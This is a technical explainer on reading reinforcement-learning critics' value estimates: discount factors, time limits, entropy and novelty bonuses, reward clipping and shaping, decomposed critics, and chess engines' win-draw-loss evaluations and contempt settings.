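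A robot that earns 1 per step for walking and never falls has a value of 100 at a γ of 0.99. Suppose a time limit ends each episode after 1,000 steps, and the last step is treated as terminal. One record in a thousand then has a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V. If the critic's inputs are the same at every step, its estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, at about 91. The time limit has the same effect as an added risk of dying, and the estimate is correct for a discount of about 0.989. The error grows with the horizon, and at a γ of 0.999 the estimate is about 500 instead of 1,000.

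*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes that when a task continues past the time limit, the target at the cut-off should still include the value of the next state. When the limit is part of the task, the paper proposes giving the agent the remaining time as an input, since it is part of the state. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested the first proposal on simulated walkers and found significant improvements, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah models, which reach the limit more readily.

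In Atari games, a program can similarly end the episode when a life is lost or when the game is over. This choice determines whether the value of a screen is the expected reward for the rest of that life or for the rest of the game. Castro found that it can change performance a great deal. Two popular software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default, and two others don't.

### Size and timing in one number

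Even with γ known and the endings handled correctly, one value isn't enough to determine when the reward will come. At a γ of 0.9, a reward of 8.1 after one step and a reward of 10 after three steps both have a value of 7.29. A second critic with a different discount can distinguish them. At a γ of 0.6, the first reward has a value of 4.86 and the second 2.16. For a single reward R after t steps, the ratio of the two critics' values is (0.9/0.6)ᵗ = 1.5ᵗ, whatever the size of R. Here the ratios are 1.5 and 3.375, so the delays are one and three steps. Dividing each value by γᵗ then gives the size of the reward.

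Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, set out the general case. Moving the discount outside the average gives

V_γ(s) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

where E[rₜ] is the expected reward t steps after s. For a fixed state and policy, the value is a function of γ, and the expected rewards are its coefficients. Mathematicians know this as a z-transform, the counterpart in discrete time of the Laplace transform. It is invertible: values at all discounts between 0 and 1 determine the expected reward at every delay.

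With a finite number of discounts, the same relation is a matrix equation, V = L E[r]. Each row of L holds the powers of one discount, and each column belongs to one delay. L has an inverse if there are as many different discounts as possible delays. With fewer discounts, different reward streams can have the same value at every discount. For example, at a γ of 0.9 and also at 0.99, a reward of 1.89 after one step is worth exactly as much as 0.891 now plus 1 after two steps. The values of these two streams would differ by 0.117 for a third critic at 0.6, but by only 0.002 for one at 0.95, which is less than the error of most learned critics. The rows of L are all smooth, decaying curves that resemble one another, so the inversion is very sensitive to noise. In practice it needs a regularised approximation, which loses some detail but is more stable.

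Masset and colleagues tested how much a learning system can extract from value estimates on a simulated track of 15 states. In every episode, a reward of size 1 to 10 appeared at a time from 1 to 15. TD learning estimated the value of the first state with discounts from the set 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network then had 2,000 episodes to learn to report the reward's timing from these values. To keep the comparison fair, the network always had three inputs. In the single-discount case, it received three copies of the value learned with one discount, and the researchers kept the best of the three choices of discount. They also varied the learning rate and the number of updates at random, because the network could otherwise have memorised the exact value for each of the 150 combinations of reward size and time.

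The network could not give perfect reports with a single discount, but with several it could report a reward's timing independently of its size. Precision depended on the number of discounts, and when the track held two rewards, five discounts did better than three. In a separate maze, the agent learned from only three runs past small random rewards and had to choose the better branch at two forks. The large reward was close by at one fork and far off at the other. The agent chose correctly 83 percent of the time with the best single discount and 94 percent of the time with the pair 0.6 and 0.99.

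Value estimates made with two discount factors can give the correct timing of a reward even when the estimates themselves are wrong. After the two successful runs in the first section's TD example, the estimate for S was 2.25, far below its true value. With a γ of 0.6, the same two runs would have produced 1.5. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives 1.5, which correctly places the prize one step after S, although the implied size of the prize is only 2.5. Masset and colleagues prove that this method recovers the timing at any stage of TD learning if rewards are positive and always arrive at the same delays.

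What the inversion recovers is the expected reward at each delay, which still mixes prize, path and policy. In the hesitant agent's corridor, a full set of discounts at S would reveal only an expected reward of 8 after one step. (Whether values at two discounts also help to identify the reward function is a separate question.)

### Discounts in dopamine neurons

In the second half of their study, Masset and colleagues look for such a set of discounts in the brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain appear to signal something like the TD error. When a cue predicts a later reward, the reward hasn't arrived yet, so the error comes almost entirely from the rise in estimated value. A neuron's response to the cue can therefore be used to measure discounted value.

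Eight mice learned that each of four odours meant water after a particular delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analysed 50. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, and others faded slowly as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the single neurons better than a hyperbolic one, and the fitted discounts averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. (Over steps of a tenth of a second, 0.56 per second is a γ of about 0.94.)

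To decode the delays, the researchers built the matrix L from discounts fitted on half of the trials and applied its regularised inverse to the responses in the other half. The decoded times closely matched the real delays, and the match disappeared when they shuffled which neuron was which. A model with one shared discount did worse at every delay except the shortest. The selection of neurons somewhat favours the theory, because the 28 excluded neurons included 17 whose responses the fitted curves failed to predict on new trials. The researchers also fitted the discounts to responses to the same odours whose delays they then decoded.

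A second task partly answers the latter worry. Mice watched a virtual corridor scroll past until a reward came after 7.35 seconds, and the researchers fitted a discount to how each neuron's activity rose or fell as the reward approached. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discounts from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, and the three longer odour delays could still be decoded better than chance using the corridor discounts. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar spread in rats. Dopamine signals reflected short horizons in one part of the striatum, a brain region that receives them, and long horizons in another.

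### Many horizons in one artificial agent

Fedus and colleagues gave a deep Q-learning agent for Atari games several outputs per action, one for each of several discounts, on top of a shared network. They wanted the agent to discount rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This curve falls quickly at first and slowly later, and it fits the choices of people and animals better than an exponential curve does. It is also an average of exponentials (for k = 1, the even average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1), so averaging the Q-values learned at many discounts approximates the hyperbolic Q-value. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already obtained hyperbolic behaviour from a population of exponential learners.

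A discount weight can be read as the chance of surviving long enough to collect a reward. If the risk per step is constant and known, exponential weights are correct. If each episode has its own unknown risk, the chance of surviving t steps is an average over many exponentials, and for a common choice of risk distribution that average is hyperbolic. Fedus and colleagues tested this in a toy environment where the agent picks one of several paths, longer paths end in larger rewards, and the risk is drawn afresh for each episode. Hyperbolic values matched the true values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount they tried.

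On Atari, the hyperbolic agent improved on its strong baseline in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned values at all the discounts and acted on only one did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from learning the extra values, and little from choosing actions hyperbolically. When combined with a common way of choosing which stored experience to replay, the method hurt performance in four of ten games. Other agents use one discount for the game's reward and another for a novelty bonus.

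The inversion from values back to rewards and their timing works only if all the values are for the same behaviour. In a Q-learning agent with many value outputs, they may not be. If each output bootstraps from its own maximum, the value at a discount factor of 0.9 is for taking the reward of 4 now, and the value at 0.95 is for waiting for the reward of 5. These values are 4 and 4.29. Decoding them as a single reward gives about 4.6 after 1.3 steps, which matches neither available reward.

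### Can γ be inferred from a critic?

An observer who doesn't know γ can sometimes calculate it from two ordinary values. In the corridor, V(S) = γqpR and V(M) = qpR, so the factors for the prize, the path and the hesitation cancel and V(S)/V(M) = γ. This ratio is 7.2/8 = 0.9 in each of the corridors with the small prize, the unreliable path and the hesitant agent, and 7.2/10 = 0.72 in the corridor with the steep discount. Adding V(M) therefore distinguishes the steep-discount corridor from the other three, which still have identical values.

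The division works only because the step from S to M pays nothing and always succeeds, and the critic supplies neither fact. Values of 7.2 and 8 also fit a γ of 0.8 with a reward of 0.8 for the step, or a γ of 0.99 with a cost of 0.72. They fit a γ of 1 with a 10 percent chance of falling out of the corridor on the way. In general the Bellman equation gives

γ = (V(s) − expected reward of the next step) / (expected value of the next state),

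and both expectations depend on the policy and the dynamics. The observer needs to know these for at least one state whose successors have a non-zero expected value. A weaker condition is enough when two steps with certain outcomes pay the same unknown amount, as in a grid where every move costs the same. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other removes the reward, and γ is the difference between the two starting values divided by the difference between the two values that follow.

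Errors in the critic matter more the closer γ is to 1. With errors of up to 5 percent in each value, the critic could estimate true values of 7.2 and 8 as anything from 6.84 and 8.4 to 7.56 and 7.6. The inferred γ then lies between 0.81 and 0.99, and the horizon between 5 steps and nearly 200. A long stretch without reward gives a more precise estimate of γ, because the ratio of the values at its two ends is γ to the power of its length. Over 100 such steps at a γ of 0.99, the same 5 percent errors leave the estimate between 0.989 and 0.991. But if training counted time limits as endings, the estimate will include a false risk of termination, and more data won't remove it.

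Some agents have no single γ. *AdaGamma* (2026) uses a discount that depends on the state, so the ratio between S and M gives the discount for that step only. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio changes with distance, even in a uniform corridor. With weights of 1/(1 + t), a prize of 10 is worth 10 when the agent is about to collect it, 5 one step earlier, 3.33 two steps earlier and 2.5 three steps earlier. Successive ratios are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, so an observer who assumed exponential discounting would infer that the agent was more patient the further it was from the prize.

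*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) explains why an agent can abandon its own plan when its discount weights are not exponential. Only exponential weights ensure that delaying everything by the same number of steps multiplies all values by the same factor, so that the delay never changes which option is better. In the paper's example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 from home, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent leaves.

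The agent will abandon the plan that has a value of 1, and what it actually does has a value of −1. An observer who put the plan's values into the formula for γ (1 at home, −1 at the gym and a reward of −1 for buying) would get a discount factor of −2.

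## Which bonuses and rescalings are counted as reward?

To infer γ, an observer needs the expected reward of the next step, and in a real system that may not be the task's reward. The r in a critic's target is whatever number the training program puts there. Many programs add a bonus for random behaviour or for reaching unfamiliar states, cut large rewards down to 1, or give reward for partial progress. The critic then predicts this modified reward, so even a perfectly accurate critic can output a value that no agent could collect in the task.

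### The entropy bonus

Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the robot-control method that learns from a replay buffer, pays the agent for entropy in every state it visits. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, define the soft value of a state as

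V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) ]

The average of −log π(a|s) is the entropy, and the positive temperature α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

In the corridor with the small prize, Q at M is 8 for going on and 0 for quitting. Suppose α is 5. The policy with the highest soft value picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Going on has a weight of e^1.6 = 4.95 against 1 for quitting, so the agent goes on 83.2 percent of the time, and its expected reward is 0.832 × 8 = 6.66. The entropy of the choice is 0.453, which is multiplied by α to give a bonus of 2.26. The soft value of M is therefore 8.92, although the corridor never gives more than 8 and this agent collects only 6.66 on average.

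SAC's critic learns the soft Q, which leaves out the entropy of the current action. Its target is r + γV(s′), so the bonus enters only from the next state on. At M both actions end the episode, so their Q-values stay at 8 and 0. One step earlier, the Q of walking from S to M is 0.9 × 8.92 = 8.03, whereas the ordinary optimal value is 7.2. The first version of the method, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), also trained a separate network on the soft state value. That network would output 8.92 for M, while the Q-network would output 8 for the better action.

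A soft value can be high even where there is no reward. If an agent has two actions at every step, forever, and neither is ever rewarded, choosing evenly between them with an entropy coefficient of 5 still adds a bonus of 5 × log 2 = 3.47 per step. With γ = 0.9, the soft value is 34.7.

Robots usually choose actions from a continuous range, such as how hard to turn a joint, and the entropy bonus can then be negative. The policy assigns each action a probability density, which can exceed 1 when the policy concentrates on a narrow range, and −log of the density is then below zero. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust α automatically during training to keep the average entropy at or above a target, which is −6 for a simulated robot with six controls. With α at 0.2, an entropy of −6 would subtract 1.2 per step, which lowers the value of a long run by about 120 when γ is 0.99.

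The temperature also makes the agent's behaviour depend on the units of reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy. But with a temperature of 5, raising the prize from 8 to 80 would make the agent in the corridor quit about once in nine million visits instead of once in six. Automatic adjustment mostly spares designers from choosing a new temperature for each task, but the bonus's share of the critic's output then changes during training.

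A system described as using an "entropy bonus" may or may not include it in the critic's targets. PPO adds the bonus to the actor's objective and leaves the rewards unchanged, so its critic's targets contain no entropy. SAC includes entropy in the critic's targets, and this is still current practice, since the work on multi-step critics for SAC mentioned earlier dates from 2026.

### Paying for novelty

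In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random hardly ever finds one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, a training bonus for reaching something new.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes this bonus with two neural networks that receive the same screen. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers by training on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error of the prediction, which is small for familiar screens and large for new ones.

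Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, and an agent trained that way can get stuck in front of something random, such as a television showing static. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so training can remove the prediction error. When Burda and colleagues tested a version of the older bonus for comparison, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near the boundary the agent could not learn to predict which room it would be in.

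The simplest way to use the bonus is to add it to the game's reward and train one critic on the sum. Burda and colleagues instead gave the critic two outputs, or value heads, V_E for the game's reward and V_I for novelty, and added them:

V = V_E + V_I

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" uses separate value heads for the game's reward (V_E) and the novelty bonus (V_I), partly so that the two can treat the end of a game differently. V_I includes novelty from later games, because the agent can go on exploring after "game over". If novelty stopped counting there, a risky jump towards a secret room would put all future novelty at stake, and the agent would become too cautious. V_E includes only reward from the current game, because otherwise the agent could pick up a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Separate heads also allow separate discount factors. Raising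 the discount factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved play, while raising the one for novelty in the same way made it worse.

With these settings the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Two value heads did no better than one when both streams ended with the game. The gain came from treating the streams differently, which requires two heads.

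The two heads are still useful for interpreting the critic. V_I is high for a room because the predictor network has trained on few screens like it, and it falls as the predictor learns, even if the game and the agent's route stay the same. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. They suspect that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience and therefore keep earning a bonus. The sum of the two heads wouldn't show whether a high value came from that bonus or from expected points. *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses a separate head for novelty even though it discounts both reward streams at 0.997.

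### Clipping and rescaling

Even V_E in that agent doesn't predict points, because Burda and colleagues clipped each of the game's rewards to between −1 and 1. They also divided the novelty bonus by a running estimate of the spread of novelty returns. When they combined the two advantages, they gave the one from the game's rewards twice the weight of the one from novelty.

Limiting rewards in this way is called clipping, and it goes back to the first deep Q-learning agent for Atari. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1 during training, but reported test scores from the unmodified games. It clipped rewards because score scales vary so much between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores on Atari range from 10 in Surround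 to 89 million in Video Pinball, and a learning rate that works for one would fail for the other.

A critic trained on clipped rewards predicts roughly how often the agent will score, giving more weight to events that come sooner. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points or less and a ghost up to 1,600, but after clipping both are worth 1. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that in bowling, any policy that knocks down at least one pin per throw would be optimal under clipped rewards.

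Clipping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the path beyond M succeeds 80 percent of the time and leads to a prize of 10, while the detour from M gives a guaranteed reward of 4. Going on is worth 8 and the detour is worth 4. After clipping, going on is worth 0.8 and the detour is worth 1, so the policy that maximizes the clipped reward takes the detour.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets, and the network learns the normalised target (target − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives the value in the original units. Whenever μ and σ change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that the value in original units stays the same. For example, with μ = 6 and σ = 4, a raw output of 0.5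 stands for a value of 8. If μ becomes 5 and σ becomes 2, the raw output becomes 1.5 and still stands for 8. Raw outputs from different moments of training are therefore not comparable, but at any one moment all states share the same μ and σ, so the raw outputs rank states in the same order as the values in original units.

On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a deep Q-learning agent trained on clipped rewards with one that used Pop-Art and the real rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent pursued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which brings many points and starts the next level, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Both agents had a γ of 0.99 and so planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, which may explain why the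 real rewards led to a lower score in that game. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also notes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size suits many Atari games.

A third method squashes the values instead of the rewards. *Observe and Look Further* trains the critic on h(r + γh⁻¹(Q)), where Q is the critic's own squashed value for the best next action, h⁻¹ undoes the squashing, and h is close to

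h(x) = √(x + 1) − 1

for positive x. A value of 8 becomes 2, and a value of 9,999 becomes 99. By 2021, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, this had become the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards on Atari.

Squashing keeps guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but it can change the order when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose going on from M brings a prize of 8 half the time and otherwise nothing, so its true value is 4. The squashed targets are 2 and 0, and the critic learns their average, 1. Undoing the squashing gives 3. A detour with a guaranteed reward of 3.5 has a squashed value of 1.12, so it would look better than going on. The error depends on how random the outcome is, so an observer can't correct for it with h⁻¹ alone.

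These choices still matter for recent agents. Castro warned in 2025 that an agent trained with clipped rewards can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained A2C, a standard actor-critic agent, on the small game Catch with its rewards multiplied by different constants. A2C scored 0.993 with the original rewards but 0.002 when they were 1,000 times larger, although the best policy was the same. Adding Pop-Art brought the score back to 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, neither version learned to play. Designers therefore still have reasons to rescale rewards, and a 2026 critic's output is hard to interpret without knowing the training settings.

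### Shaping rewards that cancel

Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for progress before it reaches the goal. Careless shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor with the small prize also lets the agent walk back from M to S, and a designer adds 4.5 for every arrival at M. From S, walking to M and collecting the prize is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.7. Shuttling between S and M forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81) = 23.7, so the best policy never collects the prize.

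Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), any number for each state, and adds to every step from s to s′ the reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If Φ is 0 once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does, and

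V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),  Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

For the corridor with the small prize, let Φ(M) be 5 and Φ(S) be 0. The step from S to M now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but leaving M subtracts 5, whether the agent goes on or quits. At M, going on is worth 8 − 5 = 3 and quitting −5, so V′(M) = 3. At S, V′(S) = 4.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.2, the same as before. M, the state nearer the prize, had the higher value without shaping, 8 against 7.2, but now has less than half the value of S. The choice at M is unchanged, because going on still beats quitting by 8. If the agent could walk back to S, it would gain nothing by going back and forth, since the 5 it loses on leaving M, discounted once, cancels the 4.5 it gained on arriving.

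An extreme choice of potential removes the differences in value between states. With Φ(M) = 8 and Φ(S) = 7.2, a perfect critic outputs 0 at both squares for an agent that always collects the prize. Its advantages are still correct, including −8 for quitting. A critic's ranking of states can therefore be an artefact of the designer's potential. This matters when inferring the reward function or what an agent wants.

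Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling by a positive factor can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Designers who use another kind of bonus need a separate argument that it does no harm in their environment.

The potential can affect learning without being added to the reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) compares a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount at every update, so they always differ by Φ(s). The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as it does in almost all common methods. After enough training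 in the corridor, the agent with shaping would have a Q-value of 3 for going on from M and the other agent would have 8, even though their behavior would look the same.

### One output for each part of the reward

If the designer knows the parts of the reward, the critic can keep them separate. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do for a whole reward function what Burda and colleagues did for novelty. In their Lunar Lander task, a simulated spacecraft receives a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using its engines, and shaping rewards for its angle, speed and position. The total reward is a weighted sum of these components. Because an average of sums is the sum of the averages, the total Q is the same weighted sum of one Q per component:

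Q(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)

The critic has one output for each component, and each output has its own target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a′). All the outputs use the same next action a′, which comes from the agent's single policy. Policy improvement uses the sum of the outputs. MacGlashan and colleagues applied this to SAC and gave the entropy bonus its own output. In the soft corridor example, the critic would then give walking from S two values, 0.9 × 6.66 = 5.99 for the prize and 0.9 × 2.26 = 2.03 for entropy, instead of a single 8.03.

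The outputs must share the same next action because, as with Q-values at several discounts, outputs that each take their own maximum can assume different policies. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trains a two-legged robot using a critic with several outputs, raises this objection to the earlier hybrid reward architecture. Suppose M offers a prize of 10 for going on and a different kind of reward, worth 4, for the detour. Two outputs with their own maxima would learn 10 and 4 for M, a total of 14, but the agent can take only one of these rewards, so the best possible value is 10.

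Splitting the critic made learning harder at first. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. MacGlashan and colleagues found that taking the lower estimate separately for each component worked poorly. If one network predicts 6 and 2 for two components and the other predicts 3 and 4, the totals are 8 and 7, but the separate minima add up to 5. They therefore took all components from the network with the lower total. They also combined gradients using a method that favours the component improving least. With both changes, the split critic slightly outperformed ordinary SAC over eight simulated tasks.

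The separate outputs revealed faults that a single number would have hidden. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing reward went flat after touchdown, while the actual return kept rising. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's inputs did not change during that time, so the critic could not predict how much of the wait remained. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving improved the predictions. The crash output also drifted above zero after the agent had learned to land, although crashing never gives a positive reward. MacGlashan and colleagues constrained the output's sign, which made it easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned.

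A third fault appeared in a walking task with obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling affected the robot's actions far more than the reward for moving forward, and the robot stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues lowered the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot made faster progress.

They measured this effect by comparing the direction in which the total Q pushes the action with the direction it would push without a given component. The size of a component's value is a poor guide to its influence. For example, if each action at M gave an extra reward of 100, the Q-values in the small-prize corridor would be 108 and 100. The extra reward would make up most of the value but have no effect on the choice.

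Decomposition works only if the designer has the reward's separate components and they add up to the total reward. The resulting value estimates also describe only the current policy. If the reward for landing doubled, the designer could immediately compute the new total value of the old behaviour, but would have to retrain the agent to find out how it would fly under the new reward and what each component would then be worth.

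## Against which opponent is a game engine's evaluation true?

The simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander responds to its engines in the same way however the agent flies. In a two-player game, what follows a move depends on the opponent's reply, so from the agent's side the opponent's policy is part of the dynamics. The rules fix which position each pair of moves leads to, and the opponent supplies the probabilities:

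P(s′|s,a) = the total probability of the replies to move a that lead to s′.

A different opponent means a different P, and therefore different values for the same position and the same plan.

Suppose a chess player is choosing between two lines, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The quiet line always ends in a draw. The sharp line wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. If the opponent errs with probability e, the sharp line is worth e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1. That is −1 against a perfect opponent and +0.6 against one who errs 80 percent of the time. The sharp line is better when e is above one half.

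The minimax value of a position is the best result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. To compute it, one assumes that the opponent always finds the most damaging reply:

V(s) = maxₐ min_b V(position after a and b)

The minimax value here is 0 because the quiet line guarantees a draw against any opponent. A player who follows it gives up an average of 0.6 against the weaker opponent.

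Perfect play from any chess position ends in a loss, a draw or a win, so the position's minimax value can only be −1, 0 or 1. An evaluation of +0.11 therefore can't be a minimax value.

### What a value network learns from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero learns the same way. Each program's value network is trained to predict the results of these games from the positions in them. Its target is therefore the average result when both sides play as the program played in training, much as the on-policy value of a single agent assumes that agent's own behaviour.

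If the copies err 10 percent of the time in the sharp line, the network learns a value of −0.8 for it. As the copies improve, the value falls towards −1, the minimax value, although the position is the same. If the copies never learn the refutation, the value stays too high.

Training programs also add randomness to the copies' play, so the copies sometimes choose weaker moves, because two strong engines that always choose their best move produce many similar games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives AlphaZero's rule, under which the probability of a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the number of times the search visited the move and τ is a temperature. If one move has 900 visits and another has 100, the second has a 10 percent chance of being played when τ is 1 and about a 1 percent chance when τ is 0.5.

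Joshi had Leela play 100 games against itself at each of two temperature settings, with 1,000 visits per move. About 95 games ended in draws at the low setting and 42 at the high one. The low setting suits matches and the high one suits training, so a network can learn its values from much more error-prone games than those it will later play. The Leela developers partly correct for this by adjusting the training data after deliberate blunders.

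Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, also defines its scale by games against itself. According to lynx-chess' *WDL model*, an advantage of 100 centipawns (nominally one pawn) at move 32 means that the side with the advantage would win half of the games Stockfish plays against itself from that position with a set time limit. A person who reads "+1.00" as a 50% chance of winning is therefore assuming that both players are Stockfish.

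### Recomputing the odds for a given opponent

A single expected result doesn't show how often games end in a draw. Leela's networks used to output an expected score that counted a draw as half a win, but networks since July 2019 predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss (W, D and L) separately, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*. In one position, the probabilities were 39.5, 32.4 and 28.1 percent, so the expected result W − L was 0.114. A position with an 11.4 percent chance of winning and no chance of losing would have the same expected result.

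In a championship game between engines, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela's estimated probability of a draw stayed below one half until move 50. Both evaluations fit the eventual draw, but only Leela's showed that either side might still make a losing mistake.

The separate probabilities make it possible to adjust an evaluation to the players. Leela treats each result as a balance μ plus random noise of size s. The side to move wins if the sum is above 1, loses if it is below −1, and otherwise draws. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), this gives

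W = σ((μ − 1)/s), L = σ((−μ − 1)/s), D = 1 − W − L.

When μ is 1, W is one half, which matches Stockfish's convention. The engine can also recover μ and s from the network's probabilities. With a = ln(1/L − 1) and b = ln(1/W − 1),

s = 2/(a + b), μ = (a − b)/(a + b).

It then changes both numbers and computes new probabilities from them:

s′ = ρs, μ′ = μ + s²Δ

The factor ρ depends on how accurately players of a given strength play, and weaker players' play is noisier. The shift Δ, called contempt, grows with the Elo rating advantage that the user enters. A 400-point Elo advantage corresponds to scoring about 91 percent.

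Because Δ is multiplied by s², contempt matters most in sharp positions. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* uses s² as a measure of sharpness and compares two positions that Stockfish rates at about −0.5. Their sharpness values are 1.8 and 0.14, so the same contempt would shift the balance about 13 times as far in the first. Ajedrecista's *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2* relates the measure to an older rating model. A reply in the same discussion shows that the simpler WL/D ranks positions in the same order.

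Here is the calculation for two made-up positions, with ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.5:

| Position | W / D / L from the network | W − L | W / D / L with contempt | W − L with contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 / 90 / 5 | 0 | 6 / 90 / 4 | +0.02 |
| Sharp | 30 / 30 / 40 | −0.10 | 49 / 28 / 23 | +0.26 |

Contempt changes which position is better, from the quiet one to the sharp one. The formula does not model which mistakes a weaker player will make. It gives a rating advantage more weight where the outcome is more open, which is reasonable on average but can be wrong for a particular position or opponent. In the forum thread *Contempt and the ELO model*, the programmer H. G. Muller adds that refusing draws does not make an engine play better, but turns draws into wins or losses depending on the difference in strength.

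The evaluation an engine displays may differ from the one it uses to choose moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the setting WDLEvalObjectivity. At 0, the engine displays the probabilities it uses internally, and at the default of 1, it attempts to display an objective evaluation instead. When Leela chooses a move with a poor displayed score, it may have adjusted for contempt in choosing the move but not in displaying the score.

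The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used Leela's contempt setting to look for opening ideas for a player rated 2700 against one rated 2300. The engines Stockfish and Komodo reject such ideas and try to steer towards a slightly worse endgame that they can hold, so he recommends playing the lines out against Leela with the same contempt setting. The Leela team set contempt to 0 for the final of an engine championship, which it played against Stockfish.

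### Starting a piece down

In odds games, the stronger side starts with less material. An engine playing without its queen is lost against perfect play, so every move has a minimax value of −1 and these values don't help it choose. A contributor to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) makes the same point about a lost position in which one move gives up a rook and the other allows a hidden checkmate. Allowing the checkmate is the better try, because even a grandmaster might miss it.

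Early versions of the Leela odds bots relied on contempt alone. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that by early 2024 the bot that gives a knight played at about 2630 in rapid and 2700 in blitz on the scale of the international chess federation (FIDE). Volunteers then trained networks for odds games. One of them beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Komodo had earlier scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters at the same odds.

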